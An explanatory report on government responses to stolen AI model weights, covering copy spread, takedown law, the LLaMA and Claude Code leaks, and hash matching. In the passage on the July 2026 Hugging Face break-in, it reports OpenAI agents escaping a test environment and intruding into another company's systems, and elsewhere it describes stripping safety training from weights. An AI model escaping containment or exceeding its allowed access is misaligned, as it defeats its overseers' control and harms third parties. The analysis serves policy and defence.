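# What governments can do after an AI model is stolen: takedowns, legal action, containment and their speed limits

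## What is taken when an AI model is stolen

Stealing an AI model means copying its files without the developer's permission. A modern model is a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. The developer's computers set most of these numbers through training, which means processing huge amounts of text, images and other data and repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the outputs improve. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model.

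A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice for months. If police seize the thief's disk, the model is still stolen if another copy exists elsewhere. After a theft, governments can press websites to remove the files, go to court, raid servers, sanction a foreign company that uses the model, try to deny that company the chips it needs, or prepare for the harm the model could do. The effect of these measures depends on what the thief took and how many people now have it.

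### The files and what it takes to run them

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes a model's weights as effectively a single computer file, and access to that file as equivalent to having trained the model. The file's size can be estimated by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes each one takes up. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, so its download is roughly 700 gigabytes. Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose how many there are. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND estimated the size of the leading models of the time in terabytes and expected them to grow substantially. A few terabytes still fit on one consumer hard drive. The size helps the defender a little, since a transfer that large out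 of a company's network is easier to spot or block than a few pages of code.

The files are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy.

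Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the architecture, according to RAND. The architecture is the network's design, which determines which numbers are multiplied together. To answer at a useful speed, the chips should hold all the weights in their own memory, and R1's 700 gigabytes were more than any single chip of its day could hold. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold them, and cloud companies rent such servers by the hour. RAND argued that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. Software is seldom an obstacle, since free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp run most common designs, and an unusual one would require some engineering work.

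The equivalence that *Certified Safe* draws holds for using the model, but much less for building the next one. The thief does not automatically get the training data, the training code or the staff, and receives no updates, so a stolen copy becomes outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the best freely downloadable models less than a year behind the best private ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). So a company that steals a model to compete gains perhaps a year. Somebody who wants help with an attack has less reason to care about the model's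 age, because a model that can find the security holes in a hospital's software today can still find them next year unless the hospital has fixed them.

### Dual-use models

The theft of a model that could only draft letters and summarise meetings would be a commercial crime and probably nothing more. Governments also worry about models that can do dangerous things. The best-known attempt to define them is in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and was useful across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's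 examples were making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards against those uses.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its definition is no longer binding, but it is still useful without the size threshold and the point about deception. A dual-use model is then a general model that is useful for ordinary work and could also give serious help to a cyberattack or to making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Claude Mythos fits this definition by the account of its developer, Anthropic, which considers it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized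 access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

### Why safeguards stop binding

The order disregards safeguards for good reason. Mythos and most other leading American models are hosted, meaning that the weights stay on machines belonging to the developer or its cloud partner, and users only send requests and get answers. Because every exchange passes through those machines, the developer can screen requests, watch accounts for signs of misuse, close them, and fix a weakness for all users at once. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere.

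Other safeguards are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training travel with the stolen files, but they are easy to remove. According to Bengio and colleagues, people do this to open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download, by training them further on harmful material, reversing the earlier safety training, or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that a thief could then redistribute the stripped version at scale. Only one person would need the skill to remove the safeguards.

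In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, wanted AI help reading an attacker's commands while investigating a break-in to the company's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests because the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, where no provider could block their requests. A thief running a stolen model would also be free of a provider's filters.

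A stolen private model may well be more dangerous than a published one. A developer that plans to publish a model can prepare for its misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained versions of them for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A company that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to prepare for misuse in this way, and private models are usually more capable than published ones.

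### Theft, leaks, publication and distillation

News reports use "stolen" and "leaked" for events that have little in common. In a theft, somebody copies the weights without any right to them, either by breaking in from outside or by abusing a job inside the company. A leak starts with people who had the weights legitimately. The developer exposes the files by mistake, or an employee, customer or research partner passes them on. The two categories overlap, since an engineer who takes the weights out of the company fits both. The difference would matter to a prosecutor, but it hardly affects how the copies can be contained, because either way the weights are outside the developer's control.

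Deliberately publishing a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1, has the same physical result as theft but involves no wrongdoing. The decision is final because nobody can recall every copy once the public has been able to download the weights. Open-weight models are therefore useful for studying how copies spread, but their developers wanted them to spread, and nobody was trying to stop it.

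Distillation is what people most often mistake for theft. A company opens accounts with a hosted model, often in large numbers, sends it a great many questions, and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The OECD's entry on an earlier accusation of the same kind, in a database of AI incidents, is titled *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Just Security quotes the security executive Dmitri Alperovitch referring to "theft via distillation".

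The American companies may have a fair grievance about distillation, but it doesn't copy their weights. The imitator pays to train a model with different weights, which may not match the original in ability, so a hosting company has no stolen file to look for. The developer can slow distillation by closing accounts and limiting use, but these measures don't work against someone who already has the weights.

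### Three stages of spread

Once a model's weights have been stolen, the number of holders matters more than how the thief got them. A holder is anyone who has a copy, including buyers and later downloaders. In the first stage, only the thief has the weights. In the second, the thief has shared or sold them privately. In the third, someone has posted them publicly.

Some thieves have more reason than others to spread a stolen model. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model to catch up with the United States, the scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), would want to keep the theft secret, because posting the files would give its rivals the model and alert the developer. A criminal seller needs some buyers but must keep the files from spreading further, because nobody pays for a file that is free elsewhere. Public posting would likely come from an activist who thinks the weights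 should belong to everyone, or from an insider who shares them without thinking about where they will go.

This matching is a guess based on motives, because there are too few cases to test it, and exceptions are easy to imagine. An extortionist might post the weights because the developer refused to pay, a state might post them to embarrass a rival, and any buyer might pass on what they bought. Each of these brings the copy closer to being public, and no tool can reliably reverse that.

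Containment is therefore a more useful goal than recovery. It means keeping the number of holders, or their ability to run the model, below what it would otherwise be, and it can partly succeed even when recovering every copy is hopeless. When there is a single holder, containment might mean stopping the first sale. After a public posting, it might mean only that fewer people find the files or can afford to run them.

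### The record of known thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true as of early December 2026, although several incidents in 2026 sounded like weight theft.

In March, Anthropic leaked about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, when someone included an internal debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak exposed the program around the model but not the model's weights. In April, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems, according to Fortune (2026). According to published accounts, the group used the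 hosted model and had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off access. The intruder at Hugging Face in July reached internal datasets and login credentials, and the company's disclosure does not list any weights among the losses.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

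The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model. A state that stole one would have no reason to announce it, and the victim would have little reason to either. When an intruder broke into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, reasoning that no customer or partner data had been taken. The press reported the breach the following year. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the intruder is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms. Bengio and colleagues also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

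In 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Its sources concern Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in March 2023 after Meta shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. RAND's count is compatible with the finding of Bengio and colleagues because these were leaks, not break-ins.

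They also cover only the public stage. No documented case shows what happens when one thief keeps a model or a small group trades it, and such cases are the least likely to come to light. Evidence on the private stages has to come from stolen databases, hacking tools and pirated films, which governments and companies have also tried to track down. The comparison is imperfect and in one respect too pessimistic. Unlike a pirated film, which plays on any phone, a large model needs a server full of expensive chips, so some people who obtain the weights will be unable to use them.

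## How fast copies multiply and how fast they can be removed

Containing a stolen model is a race between people who copy the files and people who remove them. Simple mathematics shows how long it takes to make one copy, how quickly a few copies become thousands, and how fast they must be removed to keep up.

### The time to make one copy

Sending a file of S bytes over a connection that carries B bits a second takes 8S/B seconds, because a byte is eight bits. One terabyte (a trillion bytes) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at 10 gigabits (ten billion bits) a second. Such speeds are common in data centres, while an ordinary home connection carries 100 megabits a second.

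| Size of the weights | 10 gigabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 terabytes (DeepSeek's R1) | 9 minutes | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

These are minimum times, since real connections rarely run at full speed. A thief may also slow the transfer to make it harder to notice. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to leave the company's network, which gives the defender that long to spot it. The thief can make later copies without using a network. Writing a terabyte to a fast portable drive can take less than half an hour.

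A single server is slow at delivering a large file to many people. If it can send one gigabit a second, delivering a terabyte to each of 100 people takes about nine days. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that dates from 2001, speeds this up by making every downloader a source. The poster's program splits the file into pieces and computes a hash of each one, a short code that identifies its exact contents. A downloader's program then looks up who else has the file, requests different pieces from different people, and checks each piece against its hash. It starts sharing pieces long before it has them all. If each of the 100 people can send 100 megabits a second, they and the original server can send 11 gigabits a second in total, and everyone could have the file in about 20 hours.

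Meta's LLaMA spread through BitTorrent in 2023. Once BitTorrent downloaders hold all the pieces of a file between them, people can still download it after the original server disappears. But a file becomes unavailable when too few people keep sharing it, as has happened to many old files.

### The race between copying and removal

Suppose that each copy leads to c new copies a day on average, and that hosting companies, police and others remove copies at a rate r, so that a copy survives for an average of 1/r days. When there are N copies, their number changes by (c − r)N a day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

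N(t) = N₀e^((c − r)t)

where e is about 2.718. Epidemiologists use the same equation for the early days of an outbreak, with infections in place of copying and recoveries in place of removal.

If copies would double daily without removals, the copying rate c is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per day. If each copy lasts a week on average, the removal rate r is 1/7, about 0.14 per day. One copy then becomes about 11,500 in 17 days. Without removals it would become about 131,000, so removal cuts the total by more than nine-tenths. But the number of copies still doubles every 30 hours, compared with every 24 hours without removals.

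The number of copies stops growing when r equals c. In this example, that happens when the average copy lasts 1/0.69, or 1.44, days, and the number falls if copies are removed faster. This break-even lifetime is always 1.44 times the doubling time. If copies double every six hours, they must be removed within about nine hours on average to stop the growth. If a private group doubles its membership once a month, the police have about six weeks on average to remove each copy, although private copies will be much harder to find.

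Network speed seldom limits how fast copies multiply. If each holder of a one-terabyte model uploaded it at a gigabit a second, the number of copies could double about ten times a day. If the number doubled only once a day, the limit would mostly be how fast people hear about the file and decide they want it.

The formula gives an average, which can mislead when there are only a few copies. If copying and removal happen at random and c is larger than r, a single copy and all its descendants die out with probability r/c. In the example, that is about 21% for one copy, but about one in seven million for ten, because all ten lines have to die out. Slow removal therefore has a fair chance of eliminating every copy when a lone thief has only just begun to share, but almost no chance a few days later.

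The model's most serious omission is offline copies. Suppose there are 1,000 copies online and officials remove each in half a day on average, well below the break-even point. Suppose also that one in ten new copies goes onto a disk kept offline. Within a week almost all the online copies are gone, but people have made about 50 offline copies, and any of their owners can post the file again.

The formula also has no limit on demand. If copies double daily, one copy becomes more than a billion in 30 days, but far fewer than a billion people have a use for a terabyte of weights. Real growth slows as the people who want the file get it, so the formula's later figures are too high. This slowdown doesn't help the government much, because by then most of the people it was worried about have a copy.

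### Why finding every copy is harder than working quickly

A government can usually speed up removal by hiring more people or automating the work, but finding every copy becomes less likely as the number of copies grows. If a search finds each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it finds all of n copies with probability 0.99ⁿ. This is 37% for 100 copies and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 copies. To have an even chance of finding all 1,000, the search would need to find each one with a probability of about 99.93%.

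The assumption that copies are found independently of each other is convenient but probably not very good. A search will almost certainly find a copy on a popular website but miss one stored offline, such as on a drive in a desk drawer. The chance of recovering every copy therefore depends mainly on whether anyone has kept one offline, and better internet searches don't change that.

A takedown effort that misses ten copies out of 1,000 still removes 99% of them, and it may count as successful containment if the ten holders keep the files to themselves or cannot afford to run them. But if they start sharing again and copies double daily, there will be 1,000 copies again in under a week.

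### Four delays

Removing a copy takes four steps. Somebody has to notice the theft or find a copy (detection) and establish whose model it is and who has it (attribution). An official, a judge or a hosting company's lawyers must then decide to act (authorisation), and somebody has to carry out the deletion, raid or account block (execution).

Copying continues while these delays add up at the start of a case, so their total length determines how many copies exist when removal begins. After that, investigators know what to look for and may already have the authority to act, so each further copy can be removed faster. The amount of attribution needed also depends on the tool. A hosting company can delete a file once it knows the file is stolen, but police must identify a suspect before they can arrest anyone.

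The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides dates for detection and attribution, although it was not a theft of weights. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), they began trying to leave the test environment around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected the break-in earlier that week. Detection therefore took two to five days. Two is more likely, because OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity, which ended on 13 July.

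Hugging Face still did not know whose models were behind the break-in. Reuters reported that OpenAI's staff found clues in the company's own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that the two companies first discussed the break-in on or around 20 July. OpenAI publicly announced on 21 July that its models were involved. The headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) fits the time from 11 July to that announcement, though Reuters' dates put the private conversation about a day earlier. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, twelve days before the announcement.

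An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its account contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. OpenAI's technical report in August confirmed that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Attribution came roughly a week after the break-in ended, even though the responsible company had logs of its models' actions and was willing to admit responsibility. A thief would presumably cooperate less. Detection can also take much longer than it did in July. OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May. OpenAI disclosed part of that activity in its August report, and an independent researcher found more of it in September, almost four months later, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

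If a thief started with one copy of a stolen model and the number doubled daily, there would be 1,024 copies when removal began ten days later. A spy service that kept the model to itself might still have only one. The same delay can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the thief does with the files, which the government often will not know.

### The Liberator gun files

The closest precedent for a government ordering a dangerous file off the internet is the case of the Liberator, a plastic handgun that people could make with a 3D printer. Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, published the plans in May 2013 through a group called Defense Distributed. Because he did this openly, the US State Department had very little to investigate and could go almost straight to authorising and executing a takedown.

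The State Department demanded the plans' removal about three days after the group released them. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, a commentary on a University of North Carolina law journal site, the group released the plans on 5 May, and the department's letter of 8 May demanded the removal of those plans and nine other files for printable gun parts. A Forbes report quoted in Reason's *State Department Cracks Down on 3D Weapons for "Export Control" Violations* puts both events a day later, with the plans released on Monday and the letter arriving on Thursday.

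The department relied on the Arms Export Control Act and the regulations under it, which restrict the export of weapons and technical data about them. It argued that posting the plans where foreigners could download them might be an unlicensed export. It was able to act within days because it told Wilson to take the files down before it had decided whether the rules covered them. Its review of that question took nearly two years.

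Wilson complied, but people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in the first two days. Most of those downloads came from Mega, a file-hosting service based in New Zealand, rather than the group's own site, according to AIwire (2013). After Wilson took the files down, Mega had given no sign that it would remove its copies, and The Pirate Bay, a website that lists BitTorrent files, was still distributing them. Motherboard's *After 100000 downloads State Department orders 3D printed gun files taken down* quotes Wilson as saying that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard." The ABA Journal relayed the view that copies posted abroad had put the matter beyond the control of US authorities. Gizmodo predicted that the ban would make people want the files more. If so, the order raised the copying rate as well as the removal rate, though nobody seems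 to have measured either.

Growth from one copy to 100,000 in two days is equivalent to doubling about every three hours, which would give a break-even copy life of about four hours. However, exponential growth doesn't describe this case well, because so many of the downloads came from one host. If the downloads came at an even pace, Mega might have prevented close to half of them by deleting the file after the first day. When a file spreads from one central site, fast action against that site can prevent many downloads, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already taken.

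Model weights could not spread quite as easily as the Liberator plans, which were small enough to download in moments. Delivering a terabyte to 100,000 people in two days would take 4.6 terabits a second in total, or 46 megabits a second per person. Many home connections can download at that speed, but fewer can upload at it, so a BitTorrent release of a large model would probably take more than two days to reach that many people.

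The legal argument over the gun files lasted eight years. Wilson's group sued the State Department in 2015, arguing, among other things, that the demand violated the right to free speech. That August, a federal judge in Texas declined to suspend the restrictions, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2016. In June 2018, the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. The group posted files again on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia went to court, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's permission to publish. The judge extended the block in August, and Wilson responded by selling the files to American customers and sending them privately, which the order did not forbid.

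In 2020 the government moved responsibility for such files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Another judge blocked the move for the gun files, and an appeals court lifted that order in April 2021. The Commerce Department's rules then required a licence to post files that a printer could use directly. Throughout these years, people could find copies of the Liberator plans on other websites.

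Somebody who posted stolen weights would have a much weaker free-speech claim than Wilson, who was publishing his own group's work, and a court might well decide the case faster. But Wilson put his name on the files and took them down when the government asked, and somebody posting stolen weights might not do either.

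## Takedown notices to websites that host the files

When the person who posted stolen weights won't remove them or can't be identified, the developer or the government has to turn to the company hosting the files. They usually send it a takedown notice, a demand to remove or block the files. Most takedown notices rely on copyright law, which gives hosts a financial reason to comply.

### The copyright procedure

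In the United States, the takedown procedure comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which frees hosts from liability for what their users upload if they follow its rules on notices. Without that protection, damages could ruin a website with millions of users, because a copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for a single infringement. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains how the procedure works at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code.

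Only the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, may send a notice, so a government agency can't send one for a private developer's model. It has to persuade the developer to send one, and a developer that wants to keep the theft quiet may hesitate because GitHub publishes the notices it receives.

The sender of a takedown notice must identify the original work, give the address of the infringing copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the owner. Errors in the form of the notice delay the process. In March 2025, Anthropic had to resubmit a notice about its programming tool, Claude Code, after GitHub asked for changes to the first version (Anthropic, 2025).

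GitHub checks that a notice is complete but "exercises little discretion" beyond that. If the sender says that a whole repository (the folder that holds a project's files) infringes, GitHub disables it "expeditiously". The DMCA uses the same word without specifying a number of hours. If only some of the files infringe, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them, so a notice sent on a Friday evening may have no effect until Monday. GitHub would presumably disable a repository full of stolen weights without this wait.

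The user can reply with a counter-notice claiming the removal was a mistake. GitHub passes it to the copyright owner, who has 10 to 14 business days under the DMCA to show that they have sued. Otherwise GitHub restores the files. The DMCA requires the user to give a name and address and accept the authority of a federal court, which a thief in hiding is unlikely to do. But an activist willing to be sued could have the weights back online in two or three weeks unless the developer went to court.

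GitHub users can copy someone else's repository into their own account with one click, which GitHub calls forking. Disabling a repository used to disable all its forks too. In October 2014, GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* that copyright owners would have to name each fork they wanted disabled, since some forks differ a great deal from the original. GitHub makes an exception when a repository and its forks number more than 100. It may disable them all if the sender swears to having reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that most of them infringe. If a user downloads the files and uploads them as a new project, that copy doesn't count as a fork, so the owner has to find it and send another notice.

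### Whether copyright covers weights

A copyright notice depends on someone owning a copyright, and it is unclear whether anyone owns one in a model's weights. American copyright protects original works by human authors. Developers choose the training data and write the training program, but a computer sets the weights. The large sums developers spend don't help their claim, because the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that effort alone is not enough for copyright.

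Developers can reply that a camera also does the mechanical work, yet the photographer owns the picture. That comparison is weak, because a photographer decides what is in the frame, while nobody at an AI company decides the value of any single weight. Developers can also point out that American law defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. No American court appears to have settled whether copyright protects model weights.

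Copyright may also not protect code written by AI. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's staff wrote about 90% of Claude Code with Claude Code itself. The US Copyright Office refuses protection when an AI system, not a person, determines the traditional elements of authorship. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Programmers who closely direct an AI tool and rework its output have a better claim, but it is uncertain how much of the program they would own.

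Doubt about whether copyright covers model weights seldom stops a takedown, because hosts don't check that the claimed copyright is valid. It matters when a user files a counter-notice, or when a foreign host wants a reason to refuse. Trade-secret law may suit stolen weights better, but it has no equivalent of the DMCA notice, so the developer would need a court order to force removal.

### LLaMA, 2023

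Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, under a licence that barred commercial use. By 3 March a user of the message board 4chan had posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set. Others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice dated 20 March through a contractor, OpSec Online. The notice named one repository, llama-dl, and included the sworn statement about forks. GitHub published the notice the next day and said it had applied it to a network of 403 repositories. Meta took 17 days after the leak to send the notice, and GitHub acted on it in about a day.

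The notice also did not remove the weights themselves. The llama-dl repository held a tool for downloading them from elsewhere, because the full set was about 220 gigabytes, far too large for an ordinary GitHub repository. Disabling 403 copies of the tool made the weights less convenient to get but did not affect the BitTorrent copies.

By then people had also adapted the models to cheaper hardware. One user ran the largest, with 65 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran a 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook. Researchers at Stanford University trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions. The threat of legal trouble led them to hold back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but anonymous users kept working with the models.

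On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked him to explain by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to prevent a leak, and how it had tracked the copies since, including any takedown notices. The senators did not expect the weights to be recovered, writing that open models, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors".

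Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and let most companies use them commercially for free. It also published the weights of later models, including Llama 4 in 2025. Copies of the original LLaMA remained on Hugging Face for years, but Meta soon had little reason to keep pursuing takedowns, so the case is a poor test of what a determined campaign could achieve.

### Claude Code, 2026

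Anthropic acted much faster after the Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026, which exposed program code but no weights. A file of about 60 megabytes let anyone reconstruct the code. Users copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub had disabled more than 8,100 repositories by 1 April. Anthropic had told GitHub that most forks infringed as much as the original, and GitHub again disabled a whole network of repositories. But many of them were forks of a project that Anthropic had made public, and contained no leaked code. One programmer lost access to a fork in which he had only edited a public file. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this and was working with GitHub to fix it.

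Within hours, Anthropic cut the notice to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest, according to Jenkins. The final notice covered about 1% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. Press reports often gave the larger number, which is not a reliable count of leaked copies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the removal of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations", and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reported over 8,100 takedown requests.

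One mistaken notice can affect many users. GitHub received 2,661 DMCA takedown notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. A government might accept thousands of mistaken removals for a few hours if the files could help somebody make a weapon. But if mistakes happened often, programmers who lost their work would be less forgiving, and hosts might take longer to check notices.

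Even an accurate notice would not have stopped the Korean developer Sigrid Jin from rewriting the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. Jin did this overnight with OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and published the result as Claw-Code, which gained 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. It was still online on 30 April. Jenkins notes that nobody has tested in court whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that the leaked code also spread to decentralised platforms that no single takedown could reach.

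A thief could not rewrite a model's weights in this way. A programmer or another AI can read Claude Code's instructions and express them differently, but nobody can read a list of billions of numbers and write an equivalent one. The closest method is distillation, which requires asking the model a great many questions and training a new model on its answers. But a thief can easily change the stolen weights slightly, which is enough to evade the simplest automatic filters.

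### Matching copies by hash

Sending a notice for every copy is slow, so large hosts automate part of the work. After removing a file, the host stores the file's hash and compares it with the hash of each new upload. If the two match, the host can block the upload before anyone sees it.

The best-known test came on 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live, and that the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. People viewed the video about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

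In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, more than 1.2 million of them blocked at upload. Automatic matching thus stopped about four in five of the copies Facebook found, and up to 300,000 were posted before it removed them. The true success rate would be lower if Facebook missed any copies. Users had cropped the video, filmed it playing on a screen, or edited it in other ways, and Facebook and its partners identified more than 800 visually distinct versions.

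Facebook could catch some altered copies because the hashes that hosts use for video tolerate small changes. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters one weight slightly or saves the weights in another format, even though the model's answers stay practically the same. A host can catch copies in which only a few weights have changed by hashing the file in small pieces, because most pieces will still match.

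Looking up a file's hash doesn't help with most derivatives, the changed copies of a model that people make for ordinary reasons. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so nearly every piece of the file changes. Within about a week of the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the start-up Unsloth had compressed the model from roughly 700 gigabytes to 131. Further training can also change every weight, and merging two models produces weights found in neither. Fingerprinting can identify a model after some of these changes, but this takes more work than looking up a hash.

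Hashes are still useful in the first hours, when most copies are likely to be exact. BitTorrent's hash checks help keep them exact. A developer can compute the hashes of its weights before any theft and give them to hosts when it reports one, without sending the weights themselves.

### Removal deadlines

Some laws give hosts a fixed time to remove other kinds of material.

| Law | Material | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
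|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content, in force for hosts since June 2022 | Material that incites terrorism or gives instructions for it | An order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| US Take It Down Act, in force for platforms since May 2026 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours |
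| US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Copyrighted works | A valid notice from the owner | No fixed time; "expeditiously" |

In each case, the time limit starts when the host receives an order, request or notice, so it excludes the time a file is online before anyone finds it. If copies double daily, they must be removed within about 35 hours on average to stop their number from growing. A host that used its full 48 hours would therefore be too slow even if somebody reported each copy immediately. A one-hour limit would leave more than a day to find each copy and issue the order.

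A one-hour deadline is demanding for a small host with nobody on duty at night. The EU regulation partly allows for this. An authority that has never sent a host an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending its first one, except in an emergency.

Neither fixed deadline covers stolen weights as such. The American law is about images of people. The European definition of terrorist content includes instructions for making weapons, but it would be a stretch for a prosecutor to argue that a model able to write such instructions qualifies, because the weights are not themselves instructions and a dual-use model has many lawful uses. The EU's broader Digital Services Act requires hosts to handle reports of any illegal content, which could include stolen weights, in a timely way, but it sets no fixed deadline.

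A government that wants stolen weights taken down within an hour would therefore probably need a new law. The rule for altered versions may be the hardest part to draft, because a host can check an exact copy against a hash in moments but may need days to establish where an altered model came from.

### How Hugging Face applies its own rules

Because the law sets no fixed deadline, much depends on the host's own rules, and the host for models is usually Hugging Face. Its rules prohibit content that infringes intellectual property and content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a copy of the rules on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. Stolen weights would break the first rule if their developer has intellectual property rights in them.

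Hugging Face has applied the rule on cyberattacks unevenly. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". A month later the user who had uploaded it still had other unrestricted models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. A different account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its creators said they had tested by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

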